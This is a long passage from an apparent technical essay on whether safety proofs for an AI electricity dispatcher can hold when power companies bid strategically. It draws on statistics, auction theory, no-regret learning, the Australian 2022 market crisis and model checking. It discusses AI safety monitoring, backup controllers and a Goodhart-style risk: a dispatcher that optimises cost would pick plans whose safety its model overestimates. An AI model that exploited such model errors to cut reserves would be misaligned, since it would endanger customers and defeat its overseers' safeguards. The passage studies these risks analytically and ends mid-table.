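The tests in earlier sections mostly scored models on prices, profits or mark-ups. A safety proof depends instead on how far, and how often, the total capacity that companies offer could fall below the model's prediction when the grid has little to spare. The *joint shortfall* is the size of this gap, counting only capacity that the operator could have called on in time, at any price.

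Suppose ten companies supply a grid that has 1,000 MW to spare, and the model's error for each company follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 MW. Even though the model's accuracy for each company stays the same, the joint shortfall exceeds 1,000 MW in 0.08% of hours if the errors are independent, 5% if each pair has a correlation of 0.3, and 16% if all ten are perfectly correlated.

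Averages over time can hide a joint shortfall too. *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (AEMO, 2022) describes a fortnight in which AEMO, Australia's market operator, had to order companies to make up to 4,945 MW available. A model that missed 5,000 MW for ten days and made no errors for the rest of the year would have an average error of 137 MW, or about half a percent of the market's daily peak in June 2022.

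### Three hundred years of perfect predictions

If the chance of a model error in each half-hour, ε, is one in ten thousand, Section 1's formula, (1 − ε)^n, gives a guarantee of only about 17% for a year. A 99% guarantee for the same period requires an ε of about 0.00000057, or roughly one error per century.

Statisticians use the *rule of three* to work out how much data it takes to demonstrate such a low rate. A model with error probability ε has a (1 − ε)^N chance of making no errors in N independent trials. That chance falls to 5% when N is about 3/ε, so N trials without an error give 95% confidence that ε is below 3/N. Showing that ε is below 0.00000057 would take about 5.2 million half-hours, or 300 years, without an error. A single error in the record would raise the requirement to about 470 years.

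Collecting data every five minutes instead of every half-hour doesn't help, because a year then has six times as many steps and the chance of an error at each step has to be six times lower. Even if a model had predicted offers in Britain's balancing market without an error for 25 years, that record would support a guarantee of only about 89% that it would make no errors in the next year.

Only errors in scarce half-hours can cause a shortage. Counting only those errors raises the allowed error rate but does not shorten the time needed to demonstrate it. If a year has 20 scarce half-hours, the model can be wrong in one in 2,000 scarce half-hours and still meet the 99% standard. Demonstrating that error rate takes 6,000 scarce half-hours, which at 20 a year is again 300 years.

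Other engineering fields avoid this problem by having many copies of the same thing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Three hundred similar bridges provide 300 bridge-years of evidence in one year. There are far fewer electricity markets, their rules differ, and a jump in world gas prices can disturb many of them at once.

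### What happens when errors cluster

In the formula, ε must be an upper limit on the chance of an error in each half-hour, given that none has occurred so far. A long-run average error rate is weaker evidence. An average of one error in ten thousand half-hours is about 1.75 errors a year. If they were spread evenly enough for every year to contain at least one, the guaranteed probability of a year without errors would be zero instead of 17%.

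Real errors are more likely to come in runs, because their causes last. A company that runs short of coal stays short for days, and one whose forward contracts expire has a new reason to withhold in every hour when supply is tight, until it signs new ones. If errors occur at the same average rate but in runs of 20 half-hours, about 92% of years contain no errors.

When a model's errors come in long runs, more years pass without an error, and an error-free record is less informative. A bidder model that is wrong in one half-hour in 10,000 on average, always for ten hours at a time, has about a 65% chance of getting through five years without an error, although a failure could begin on any day. Someone who saw that error-free record and treated its 87,600 half-hours as independent would conclude that the error rate was below one in 29,000. A ten-hour failure is also harder for the grid to survive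 than 20 separate half-hour ones, because batteries run down and the operator has no time to restore its reserves.

Errors also tend to occur when supply is tight, as section 1 explained. If all 1.75 errors a year fall in the 20 scarcest half-hours, the model is wrong in about 9% of those half-hours, even though it is right 99.99% of the time overall.

### Where the market models stand on the framework's levels

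A long record of good predictions would still not be enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe, because errors can spread into decisions and persist when the system updates itself. People must also be able to inspect and test the model's assumptions, a requirement that Dalrymple and colleagues' levels cover.

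| Model of bidders | Highest plausible level | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with neural-network bidders, such as ASSUME | 1 | Nobody can read the bidders' rules |
| Probability distribution fitted to past bids | 1 | It has no account of why companies bid as they do |
| Machine-learned collection of causal models | 2 | Records may not show which models deserve most weight |
| Cournot or supply function model | 3 | Experts would have to approve assumptions that often fail |

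The market-clearing code in a trained simulator may be easy to understand, but the bidders' choices come from thousands of learned parameters. An auditor can run the program and look at the bids, but can't examine every situation in which an agent might withhold capacity. *AI and World Models* (2026) would exclude such simulators. It argues that a world model must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one, and that people can prove useful things about it only if its builders use symbolic methods or conventional software instead of neural networks.

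A fitted distribution, such as a table of how often each company offered each quantity, belongs at Level 1 because the framework asks for causal models from Level 2 upwards, although a table this easy to read is not quite a "black box". Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains the difference with a self-driving car. A statistical model may learn that poor visibility is associated with collisions, but a safety argument requires knowing what happens when visibility deteriorates. Bid records could mislead in the same way. If operators let reserves run low only on days when they expected plenty of offers, the records would show low reserves and generous offers together. That pattern would not hold if an AI dispatcher cut reserves every day.

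**Learned causal models.** Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write small probabilistic programs that describe the system, and using Bayesian methods to weigh many candidate theories against the data. For a power market, each program might describe one combination of motives, contracts and software providers. Experts could then check that the collection gave reasonable weight to the Cournot model, supply function models and models in which companies act as one. Weighting several models would be more honest than choosing between the two German models of section 4, which fitted prices almost equally well. But the weights for strategies that no company has yet tried would depend largely on the modeller's starting assumptions.

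Equilibrium models such as Cournot and supply function models can reach Level 3 in form, since an expert can read every equation and ask for evidence for every input. This openness is an advantage, but experts must also judge whether the assumptions are true. In Texas, they would have had to reject, for most companies, the assumption that a company makes its best reply to its rivals, and in California they could not have seen the forward contracts.

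A Level 4 model of the wires could be combined with a Level 3 model of the bidders, but wherever supply depends on the bidders, the guarantee is no more reliable than the model of the bidders.

### Optimisation makes model errors worse

An AI dispatcher searches for cheap plans that the model predicts are safe, and a plan can look cheap and safe because the model has overestimated what companies will offer.

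Suppose the dispatcher compares 100 plans that would all really leave the same spare capacity. For each plan, the model's estimate of that capacity has an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 MW. The dispatcher picks the plan with the highest estimate. On average, that plan has about 250 MW less spare capacity than the model predicts. If the dispatcher compares 10,000 plans, the average gap grows to about 385 MW. Real plans would share many of the same errors, which weakens the effect, but a better optimiser can still make a given model less reliable. A verifier that checks the chosen plan against the same model would not detect the overestimate.

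Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar danger for safety specifications, which they call *Goodhart's law*. A measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. They also say that designers should assume powerful AI will create situations unlike those in its data. A grid dispatcher would do this as soon as it saved money by holding smaller reserves, because the records contain few days with reserves that small. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that people's reactions shift with a robot's movements, so a model has to predict the reactions too. The bidders in section 6 likewise react to the dispatcher, so a grid model has to predict their reactions.

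Updating the model with new data may not correct the error. For example, a dispatcher that never calls on an idle plant gets no evidence about whether the plant would respond.

An operator could bar the dispatcher from letting reserves fall below the lowest level on record, then lower that limit in small steps as data arrived. For physical models, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar rule that would keep a system within the conditions where the theory is known to work. The rule makes sense for bidders too, but it would delay most of the savings from smaller reserves.

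### The dispute over modelling social systems

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can model people and institutions well enough for a proof. They argue that a proof applies only to symbols, and someone still has to show that the symbols match the world. The modeller also needs accurate data about the starting conditions, which in a power market include contracts, fuel stocks and the true condition of each plant. These data may be harder to get than the equations. Some critics add that any description cautious enough to be certainly true will be too broad to support a useful proof. That happened in section 1, where no controller could pass once the proof allowed the large company to offer nothing.

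Supporters answer that a model can be correct without being precise. For example, the proof in section 1 needed only 450 MW from the large company, not its bid curve. This is a good answer to the demand for a perfect simulation, but somebody still has to justify the 450 MW figure.

Supporters also concede that their approach works less well where the outcome depends on individual choices that don't average out. The offers of a handful of large generators don't average out the way household demand does. During the Australian crisis of 2022, AEMO's day-ahead forecasts of peak demand across the whole market were all within 3% between 10 and 24 June, but generators withdrew capacity on a scale that AEMO had not planned for.

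Dalrymple and colleagues defend their approach more generally by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, and it is a reason to write the assumptions down. Ammann similarly argues that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully.

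Dalrymple and colleagues go further and say that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it at all. For a grid, this seems too strong if "accurate" means predicting bids well. An operator that can't predict bids can still protect customers by holding more reserve or using legal powers to order plants to run. Dalrymple and colleagues could fairly reply that a large reserve itself reflects a cautious world model. But that is a reason to make cautious assumptions about bidders rather than to trust an equilibrium forecast.

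They also argue that any AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous shows that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing for markets, because a trader can make a fortune from one strategy that usually works, while a safety proof has to hold in every hour when electricity is scarce.

### Can monitoring catch a sudden withdrawal in time?

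If the model can't be right all the time, the operator could monitor the system as it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. A grid can't safely run without a controller, so a trustworthy backup has to take over if the main one is switched off. Ammann describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together as one system.

The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate enough, and monitoring checks whether it still is. Monitoring is therefore useful even if the guarantee is real, though some critics object that it would be pointless. The more serious question is whether monitoring can detect an inadequate model quickly enough.

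Australia in June 2022 is a useful test. Fuel was scarce and expensive, and many plants were out of service. The market's rules capped a region's price at A$300 per megawatt-hour once the sum of its prices over seven days passed a threshold. At May's gas prices of A$30–50 per gigajoule, a plant that needs 10 gigajoules per megawatt-hour would have spent A$300–500 per megawatt-hour on fuel alone, so it could have lost money by running at the capped price. The Australian Energy Council (2022), an industry body, adds that the market was short of energy rather than capacity, and that the cap stopped companies from saving scarce fuel by raising their offer prices.

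| June 2022 | Capacity ordered to be available (MW) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 | Queensland runs short of reserve |
| 12 | 260 | The price cap takes effect in Queensland |
| 13 | 3,544 | The cap spreads to three more regions |
| 14 | 4,868 | AEMO calls on emergency reserves |
| 15 | 4,945 | AEMO suspends the market |

At 6 p.m. on 10 June, reserves in Queensland fell so low that one more large failure could have forced AEMO to cut customers off. Its forecasts had not warned of a shortage that severe. At 6:21, AEMO asked the market to respond, and its first orders took effect about 40 minutes after the shortage began. On the morning of 13 June, the power line between Queensland and New South Wales ran above its secure limit for about an hour. AEMO had already ordered plants to produce more, but they took time to do so.

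AEMO avoided involuntary customer disconnections, although it expected shortfalls of up to about a third of peak winter demand at times if it did not intervene. This shows that an operator can manage a very large withdrawal if it has legal powers, emergency reserves and cooperative companies. It does not show that AEMO had time to spare, and the 40 minutes in Queensland would have been more dangerous with smaller reserves.

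A monitor could have watched the causes of the withdrawal as well as the offers. Queensland's running total of prices climbed from about A$825,000 on 7 June to A$1,359,100, the threshold that triggered the cap, on 12 June, so the monitor could have seen the cap coming days ahead. An equilibrium model that included fuel costs would have shown that the cap was a danger, whereas a distribution fitted to ordinary days would not. But a monitor that waited for the cap to take effect would have been too late, because companies changed their bids on 10 June, two days before the total reached the threshold.

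Monitoring can also reduce the evidence needed for the proof. Suppose the model fails in at most 10% of years, and the monitor and backup together fail to handle at most 10% of those failures. The combined risk is then at most 1% a year. By the rule of three, supporting each 10% figure with 95% confidence takes 30 error-free years for the model and 30 successful trials of the monitor and backup, some of which could be drills. Without monitoring, supporting the 1% figure would take 300 years of error-free predictions.

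Multiplying the two risks is valid only if the backup is as reliable in the crises in which the model fails as it was in the trials. In Australia, several protections weakened at the same time. Breakdowns shut down another 2,800 MW of large plants between 9 and 13 June. High prices had led industrial customers to cut their use, by about 630 MW in two states on the evening of 10 June, but the price cap weakened their incentive to do so. AEMO suspended the market because its automated dispatch system could not handle the number of special instructions the crisis required. If a backup fails in half of such crises, the combined risk in the example rises from 1% to 5% a year.

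Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving the AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. With ε at one in ten thousand, the guarantee for a single day is 99.5%. With daily renewals, the guarantee for a full year is still 17%, unless each renewal reduces ε by using new information, such as that day's fuel stocks and plant conditions.

Even a perfect monitor can't replace reserves. Suppose companies withdraw 1,000 MW at once, and replacement plants start adding 20 MW a minute ten minutes after they are ordered to. If the operator gives the order immediately, the replacements cover the whole loss after an hour. But they supply nothing for the first ten minutes, so the operator needs 1,000 MW of reserve available immediately. With only 600 MW, it has to cut off 400 MW of demand for ten minutes, and it can't reconnect all customers until minute 30.

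A faster monitor shortens the time the reserve has to last. If the operator takes 40 minutes to give the order, the reserve has to supply about 1,250 megawatt-hours instead of 583. In both cases, the proof requires an upper limit on how much capacity the companies could withdraw before the replacements arrive.

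## Can a proof cover a range of possible behaviour instead of one prediction?

No one will collect 300 years of error-free predictions about bidders. The alternative is a nondeterministic model, which allows a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for people in general. The proof then covers every behaviour in the set, and someone has to justify excluding everything outside it.

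This example uses the five-company market of section 2. It assumes that customers need 10,556 MW, the amount the five would sell if they all offered at marginal cost, and that neither customers nor small suppliers can react within the hour. The operator has 1,700 MW of reserve from other owners, so the five companies must supply at least 8,856 MW. The table gives the largest shortfall in the companies' sales below 10,556 MW under different assumptions, all without forward contracts.

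| What the proof allows the companies to do | Largest shortfall (MW) | Does 1,700 MW of reserve cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that rules and physics allow | 10,556 | No |
| Complete withdrawal by at most two companies | 4,222 | No |
| Complete withdrawal by at most one company | 2,111 | No |
| Any equilibrium between marginal-cost offers and Cournot | 1,649 | Yes |
| Only the straight-line supply function equilibrium | 218 | Yes |

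Conditions such as "companies don't make the same costly mistake forever" fall roughly between withdrawal by one company and equilibrium. The shortfall they allow depends on how strict they are.

The wider sets in the table don't always contain the narrower ones. In the Cournot equilibrium all five companies hold back a little, which differs from one company withdrawing while the others supply as usual. If all five choose their Cournot quantities and one of them then withdraws, only 7,125 MW remain and the shortfall is 3,431 MW. A proof that covered each case separately would miss this combination.

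### Limiting how many companies withdraw

The widest set of possible behaviour assumes nothing about what companies want, so only a mistake about the rules or the plants could make it wrong. But it includes all five companies withdrawing at once, and no practical reserve could replace them all, so nothing can be proved with it.

A proof could assume that only a limited number of companies withdraw at once, since separate owners rarely withdraw at the same time. This extends existing practice, because grid operators already plan to survive the sudden loss of their largest power station or line. In this market, covering the withdrawal of one company would take another 411 MW of reserve, and each further company would take another 2,111 MW.

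A single week can disprove a limit on how many companies withdraw capacity at once, because one cause can affect many of them. In Australia in June 2022, a price cap and scarce fuel led many companies to withdraw capacity together. In California, the utilities' financial crisis gave every supplier that sold to them the same reason to stop. Shared software could have a similar effect. If three of the five companies used the same provider, a single failure of its software could cause a shortfall of 6,333 MW. A better limit would count the possible causes of withdrawal, such as a software provider, a gas pipeline or a buyer that stops paying, and include every company each cause could affect.

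### Assuming only that bidders avoid obvious mistakes

Economists who study auctions have faced a similar choice between a precise model that may be wrong and weaker assumptions that give only a range. *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions* (Haile and Tamer, 2003) studies auctions in which bidders call out rising prices until only one is left. In the standard model, each bidder holds down a button as the price rises and releases it when the price reaches what the item is worth to them. Real bidders raise the price by more than they need to, stay silent or stop early. Haile and Tamer assumed only that bidders never bid more than they are willing to pay and never let a rival win at a price they are willing to beat.

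Suppose a stand of timber sells for $100, the minimum raise is $5, and a losing bidder stopped at $60. The first assumption implies that the timber was worth at least $60 to that bidder, and the second that it was worth at most $105. Haile and Tamer combine many auctions to put limits on the whole distribution of values. If the standard model is true, the limits narrow to the true distribution, so the weaker assumptions lose no precision. In their simulations and in an application to US Forest Service timber auctions, the limits could be very tight. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) object in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* that the limits are very wide in many practical cases and don't carry over directly to bidders who meet repeatedly.

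The electricity version of the first assumption is that a company never offers power below its marginal cost. This assumption limits the company's prices but not its quantities, so a company that offers nothing satisfies it.

The second assumption would be that a company never leaves a plant idle when the price covers its cost. This would help a safety proof a great deal, but it assumes that nobody withholds capacity. A large power company may gain by passing up a profitable sale, as the large company in section 1 did, whereas a timber bidder who passes up a bargain just loses it. The assumption is more reasonable for small suppliers, but many of them also left profitable capacity unused in Texas.

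Timing is another difficulty. *Partial identification of the valuations distribution in sequential English auctions* (2026) extends the approach to items sold one after another. It allows a bidder to stop early when winning now would mean giving up later opportunities worth more than today's profit. A battery owner has the same reason to refuse a profitable price, because energy sold at 5 p.m. isn't available at 7 p.m.

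### Bidders who learn from their regrets

Another weak assumption comes from research on learning algorithms. A bidder's *regret* is how much more it would have earned per round by making the best single offer every time, given what its rivals did:

regret = (total profit from the best fixed offer − total actual profit) / number of rounds.

A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret shrinks towards zero over many rounds. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes this as a lower bound on rationality, because both a company that always makes its best reply and many simple algorithms meet the standard. One such algorithm chooses each offer with a probability that grows exponentially with the offer's past profits. With k possible offers and a largest possible profit of h per round, its expected regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For 16 offers, this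 bound is 2.5% of h after a year of half-hourly auctions, or 17% after a year of daily ones.

That limit assumes the bidder can work out afterwards what each offer it could have made would have earned. The bidder doesn't need to know its rivals' plans or costs, which makes the assumption attractive for electricity. *Learning to Bid in Forward Electricity Markets Using a No-Regret Algorithm* (2024) points out that real bidders usually see only public results, such as the combined supply and demand curves and the price, whereas most theories of bidding assume they know much more.

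The no-regret assumption rules out some behaviour. When all five companies in section 2 revised their output at once, they alternated forever between 750 and 2,400 MW, and each earned an average of about $76,000 an hour. Against the same rivals, a company that always produced 2,125 MW would have earned about $271,000 an hour, so a no-regret learner would not keep cycling.

Shi and Zhang (2019), in *No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games*, proved the much stronger result that no-regret learners approach the single Cournot equilibrium, whichever algorithms they use. This holds if marginal cost never falls as output grows, and price falls at a constant or increasing rate as total output grows. The five-company market meets these conditions, so the companies would settle close to 1,781 MW each and 1,700 MW of reserve would cover the shortfall. The weaker assumption of no-regret learning therefore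 seems to give the same protection as assuming equilibrium.

However, the theorem allows exceptions, and Shi and Zhang give one that is alarming for a grid. They take a no-regret learner and make it produce nothing in rounds M, M², M³ and so on. The altered learner still has no regret in the long run, because these rounds become a vanishingly small share of the total. If M is 10 and all five companies follow this pattern, they supply nothing in six of the first million rounds. No-regret conditions limit only the average loss of profit, so they don't rule out a single hour without supply, which is enough to cause a blackout.

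The conditions are also least likely to hold when supply is tight, because the price then tends to rise faster and faster as output falls, the opposite of the shape the theorem needs. Convergence may be slow too. If a company learns only from its own profit, Shi and Zhang's error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. In the standard setting that Hartline describes, an offer affects only the current round's profit, which isn't true of batteries or of plants with start-up costs.

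Real bidders always have some regret, so a verifier has to decide how much to allow. Nekipelov and colleagues studied this in Microsoft's search-advertising auctions. They didn't know what a click was worth to each advertiser, so they calculated which combinations of value and regret would fit its bids. Some of each advertiser's listings were consistent with almost no regret, but a larger share had regret well above zero. A verifier could do the same for power companies, with unknown costs and contracts in place of the value of a click.

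Allowing even a little lost profit can allow a lot of missing power. In section 4's example, a company with 400 MW did best by selling 350 MW. If it gives up a share s of its maximum profit, it can sell as little as 350 × (1 − √s) megawatts:

| Share of maximum profit given up | Lowest output (MW) |
|---|---|
| None | 350 |
| 1% | 315 |
| 10% | 239 |
| 21%, as Reliant did in Texas | 190 |
| 85%, as the median company did in Texas | 27 |

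A limit on lost profit only weakly restricts a company's output, because profit hardly changes near its maximum. A 10% cut in output reduces profit by only 1%. The limit is weaker still if it applies to average profit over a year. A company allowed to lose 1% could then withdraw completely for about 88 hours, if every hour were equally profitable.

Learning bidders can also be exploited. Hartline explains that a rival who commits to a strategy in advance can earn more against some no-regret learners than against a fully rational opponent. A stricter standard, *no swap regret*, prevents this by requiring that the bidder would not have gained by replacing every use of one offer with another. A proof that assumed only ordinary no-regret learning would also have to cover the learners' behaviour while a large rival manipulates them.

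### Not assuming what the companies know

An equilibrium model also has to specify what each company knows about fuel costs, demand and its rivals' plants. The operator can rarely observe this. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, cover every possibility at once by imagining a mediator who knows the true conditions and privately recommends an action to each participant. The recommendations form a *Bayes correlated equilibrium* if no participant who knows only their own recommendation would gain by disobeying it. These equilibria are exactly the outcomes that could arise in ordinary equilibrium under some arrangement of private information. Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani (2021), in *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, used this result to analyse auction data without specifying what the bidders knew.

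In the simple games that Bergemann and Morris analysed, the average action is the same whatever information the players have, but the spread of actions and the correlation between them depend on that information. If a power market behaved like this, a verifier could reliably predict average output but not how often companies hold back output at the same time, which matters more for a shortage.

When companies bid whole curves, even the average becomes unpredictable. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2021) studied such markets, giving electricity as an example, in *Information, market power, and price volatility*. They found that market power could be anywhere from zero to so high that nobody trades, even if everyone's information is almost perfect. Suppose each company has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what gas will cost everyone. A high electricity price then suggests that gas is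 expensive, so each company is less eager to sell at that price. Its curve becomes steeper, so its rivals face less competition and raise their mark-ups too.

Under more natural assumptions about information, Bergemann and colleagues found a narrower range, but at the top of it companies still have as much market power as a monopoly. In the five-company market, that much market power would mean a shortfall of about 5,075 MW, three times the reserve. The Cournot limit of 1,649 MW therefore depends on the assumption that companies learn nothing about their own costs from the price.

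If companies choose quantities, as in the Cournot model, the number of companies determines market power regardless of what they know, but the price can vary far more than if they choose curves. Whether the set of equilibria is narrow enough to be useful therefore depends on whether the verifier models companies as choosing quantities or curves.

### Searching for the worst equilibrium

A verifier that accepts that the companies are in equilibrium, and fixes what they know, can look for the worst equilibrium instead of guessing which one they will choose. *Merger Analysis in Wholesale Power Markets Using the Equilibria-Band Methodology* (Hesamzadeh and Biggar, 2013) calculates the equilibria with the highest and lowest cost to society at each level of demand. These two equilibria form the edges of a band, which the paper uses to study mergers, including in New South Wales.

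The method gives each company a short list of possible offers. For any candidate combination of offers, it calculates the cheapest way to meet demand and each company's profit. It then repeats the calculation for every switch that a single company could make, and keeps the candidate as an equilibrium only if no switch would raise that company's profit. These steps can be written as one *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem, so a solver can find the most expensive equilibrium and prove that no other is more expensive.

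In *Linearization techniques for extremal-Nash equilibria*, Hesamzadeh and Biggar based an earlier version loosely on New South Wales. The code for that version has seven companies with two generating units each. A unit can offer 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its capacity, so each company has 16 strategies, which gives about 268 million combinations across the seven companies. To test a candidate combination, the program needs only 112 alternative cases, 16 for each company.

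This model is closer to what a safety proof needs than most of the models in earlier sections, because the companies choose how much capacity to offer. But each unit must offer at least 25% of its capacity, so the solver can't find an equilibrium in which a company withdraws completely. At the highest demand in the example, 14,800 MW, the market would be 3,897 MW short if all seven companies offered the minimum, and 5,558 MW short if they offered nothing. The solver would have to establish whether either outcome is an equilibrium, but it can't test the second.

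A verifier would also have to change what the program looks for. The published code labels its objective as the worst social cost but minimises it, so it finds the cheapest equilibrium. Even the most expensive equilibrium may not be the most dangerous, because two equilibria that both meet demand can cost about the same but leave very different amounts of spare capacity. It would be better to search directly for the equilibrium with the least capacity that the operator could call on.

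The worst equilibrium is only as reliable as the inputs. In the five-company market, 1,700 MW of reserve covers the worst case with 51 MW to spare. If the slope of residual demand is 10 instead of 20, the shortfall becomes 1,703 or 1,815 MW, depending on how the demand line shifts, both more than the reserve. If three companies use software that maximises their joint profit, the shortfall becomes about 2,660 MW. Tacit collusion could make it larger. Eschenbaum cites research suggesting that repeated auctions with a single market price make collusion easier, because companies gain less by abandoning it.

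A market model may have no equilibrium. In some American markets, the operator replaces an uncompetitive offer with a *default bid*, its own estimate of the generator's cost. *Market Power Mitigation in Two-stage Electricity Markets* (2023) models a market with day-ahead and real-time trading, and finds that using default bids only in real time leaves no Nash equilibrium. The statement "the grid is safe in every equilibrium" is then true only because there are no equilibria, so the operator can't use it to judge whether the grid is safe. A verifier therefore has to prove that an equilibrium exists before relying on a proof about all of them.

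The best-reply test in section 4 checks the assumption that companies are in equilibrium at all, and most companies in Texas failed it. Choosing a single equilibrium adds a further assumption but makes the proof much easier. A verifier that relied on the straight-line supply function equilibrium could certify 250 MW of reserve as enough. If the companies instead behaved as Cournot competitors, and the operator could get no more power from them, the grid would be about 1,400 MW short.

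### Letting past errors set the margin

A verifier could draw the set from a model's past errors instead of a theory of behaviour. *Conformal prediction* is a popular way to do this. Suppose a model predicts how much capacity the companies will make available. The operator takes 999 past hours that weren't used to fit the model, and measures how far the real figure fell below the prediction in each. It ranks these gaps from smallest to largest and subtracts the 990th from the model's next prediction. The chance that the companies offer less than the resulting limit is at most 1%, however bad the model is, though a worse model makes the margin wider.

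The guarantee requires the past hours and the next one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that the 1,000 gaps were equally likely to occur in any order. Bidding records don't satisfy this if a coal shortage lasts for days or a contract expires. They also don't if companies react to the margin, for example because an AI dispatcher has used it to justify smaller reserves. Adaptive versions widen the margin after each miss, which keeps the long-run share of misses close to the target, but the grid still has to withstand the misses that occur.

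Even with exchangeable hours, a 1% limit allows about 88 misses a year, and all of them could fall when supply is tight. The operator could instead set the margin using only scarce periods. If there are 20 scarce half-hours a year, keeping the total risk below 1% would take records of at least 1,999 scarce half-hours, or about 100 years. The margin would then be the largest gap in those records. The 100 years is less than the 300 in section 7 because this guarantee is an average over all the records the operator might have collected, while the figure in section 7 is for 95% confidence in the record it has.

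There is also a theoretical limit on what can be inferred from records. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine what an observer can infer about an AI agent's choices in new conditions. They assume that the agent does what it believes is best and correctly understood the effects of its actions in the old conditions. In one example, an AI chooses treatments for patients who then all start taking a second drug. Two different sets of beliefs would explain all the AI's past choices but lead to different choices for these patients.

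If the observer knows exactly what will change, past behaviour can sometimes rule out some choices, and records from several environments can rule out more. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any choice if the agent knows that something will change but not how.

The same reasoning should apply to power companies and their software if its assumptions hold for them. If an operator announces a new AI dispatcher without explaining how it works, past bids may not rule out even complete withdrawal. Publishing the exact rules and testing several versions on a small scale would help the verifier justify a narrower set of possible behaviours, but companies could also use this information to find profitable ways to withhold capacity.

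### Making the assumption true

An operator or regulator can also require companies to stay within the set. A *must-offer rule* requires owners to offer all the capacity of their working plants. Suppose one of the five companies withdraws and the other four obey such a rule. They offer 9,600 MW, which is 744 MW more than the proof needs. The 1,700 MW of reserve was too small when these four supplied only their usual 2,111 MW each, but it is now enough, provided their plants can increase output in time. No theory of what the companies want could justify such a narrow set as reliably, but the proof now depends on the companies obeying the rule.

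The rule has to cover the relevant kind of offer. The Texas rules required companies to offer cuts in output but not extra power, and some companies offered no extra power in most hours.

Working plant is also hard to define, because outsiders can rarely disprove a reported fault. If the other four companies report a tenth of their capacity out of service, truthfully or not, they can offer only 8,640 MW and the grid is 216 MW short.

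A proof that relies on fines still needs assumptions about behaviour. In the invented market, withholding 150 MW earned the large company an extra £28,000 an hour. If inspectors catch one false outage report in ten, the fine must exceed £280,000 for each hour of withholding to make it unprofitable on average. The fine works only if the company responds to money, and no fine can make a plant without fuel produce power. The proof needs fewer assumptions if the operator can start the power station remotely.

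*Contracted reserves* are plants that the operator pays in advance to be ready. The operator can test whether they deliver by calling on them without warning, rather than inferring it from prices. But the proof must also account for who owns them. If 300 MW of the 1,700 MW belongs to a sister company of the company that withdraws, only 1,400 MW may be left.

A *price cap* may not make companies supply more. Suppose the invented market has a cap of £100 per megawatt-hour. If the large company withholds 150 MW, the price rises to £100 and its profit is £16,500, still well above the £6,000 it earns by offering everything. The diesel generators would have run without the cap, but they cost £150 per megawatt-hour to run, so they stay off and the grid is 50 MW short. A cap reduces what a company can gain by withholding, but a cap below some plants' costs can cause a shortage by itself, as in Australia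 in 2022.

Rules for sellers can also change what buyers do. *Counterfactual analysis of default bid market power mitigation strategies* studies a different form of bidding from the one that had no equilibrium. It finds that if the operator uses default bids only in real time, buyers move all their purchases out of the day-ahead market. The operator would then have to arrange the whole day's supply at short notice, so a proof that relied on the rule would also have to cover the buyers' response.

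If a company breaks a rule that the proof assumes, the guarantee no longer applies, even if no blackout occurs. A more careful proof would include some breaches in the set of behaviours it covers. Suppose it allows one company to withdraw completely and the other four to have a tenth of their capacity out of service. The operator then needs 1,916 MW of reserve, compared with 1,700 MW if the other four obeyed the rule fully and 2,111 MW if they supplied only their usual output. A rule can therefore reduce the reserve needed even when companies partly break it, provided that the proof allows for the breach in advance.

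Duties also expire. National Power and PowerGen's promise to keep prices under a cap, for example, ended in 1996. A certificate that relied on such a promise would have to expire on the same day.

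## Can verification software handle participants who act strategically?

*Model checking* is a standard way for a program to check all the behaviour a proof must cover. The modeller describes the system as a finite set of states, such as "wind low, older gas plant cold, 6 p.m.", and lists which states can follow which. The modeller also writes the safety specification as a formula in *temporal logic*, which adds terms like "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The program checks every state the system could reach, and either confirms that the formula holds or returns a sequence of events that violates it. If some events are random, a probabilistic model checker calculates how likely a violation is.

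The invented market of section 1 would be easy to check because it has only 1,296 states, given three levels of wind, two gas plants that can each be cold, starting or running, and 48 half-hours in the day. With 200 plants instead of two, the plants alone would have about 10^95 combinations of conditions, without counting the companies' offers. A modeller therefore has to simplify a real grid greatly before checking it.

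### An opponent, or companies that want a profit

The simplest way to add strategic companies is to merge them into one opponent that tries to cause a shortage. The dispatcher passes if it has a strategy that keeps the risk of a shortage low enough whatever the opponent does within the limits the modeller sets. This method needs no theory of profit. It also covers collusion and shared software, because a single opponent coordinates all the companies perfectly. The limits are hard to choose, for the reasons given in section 8.

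The other way is to check only what could happen in equilibrium. Michael Wooldridge, Julian Gutierrez and other computer scientists call this *rational verification*. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on E-Nash, the question of whether a given property holds in at least one Nash equilibrium.

One good equilibrium isn't enough to establish safety. Suppose the large company in the invented market has sold 400 MW forward and chooses among the three offers from section 5. Any capacity it holds back is out of service, so the operator can't call on it.

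| Large company's offer | Profit (£) | Equilibrium? | Does the grid survive losing 150 MW of wind? |
|---|---|---|---|
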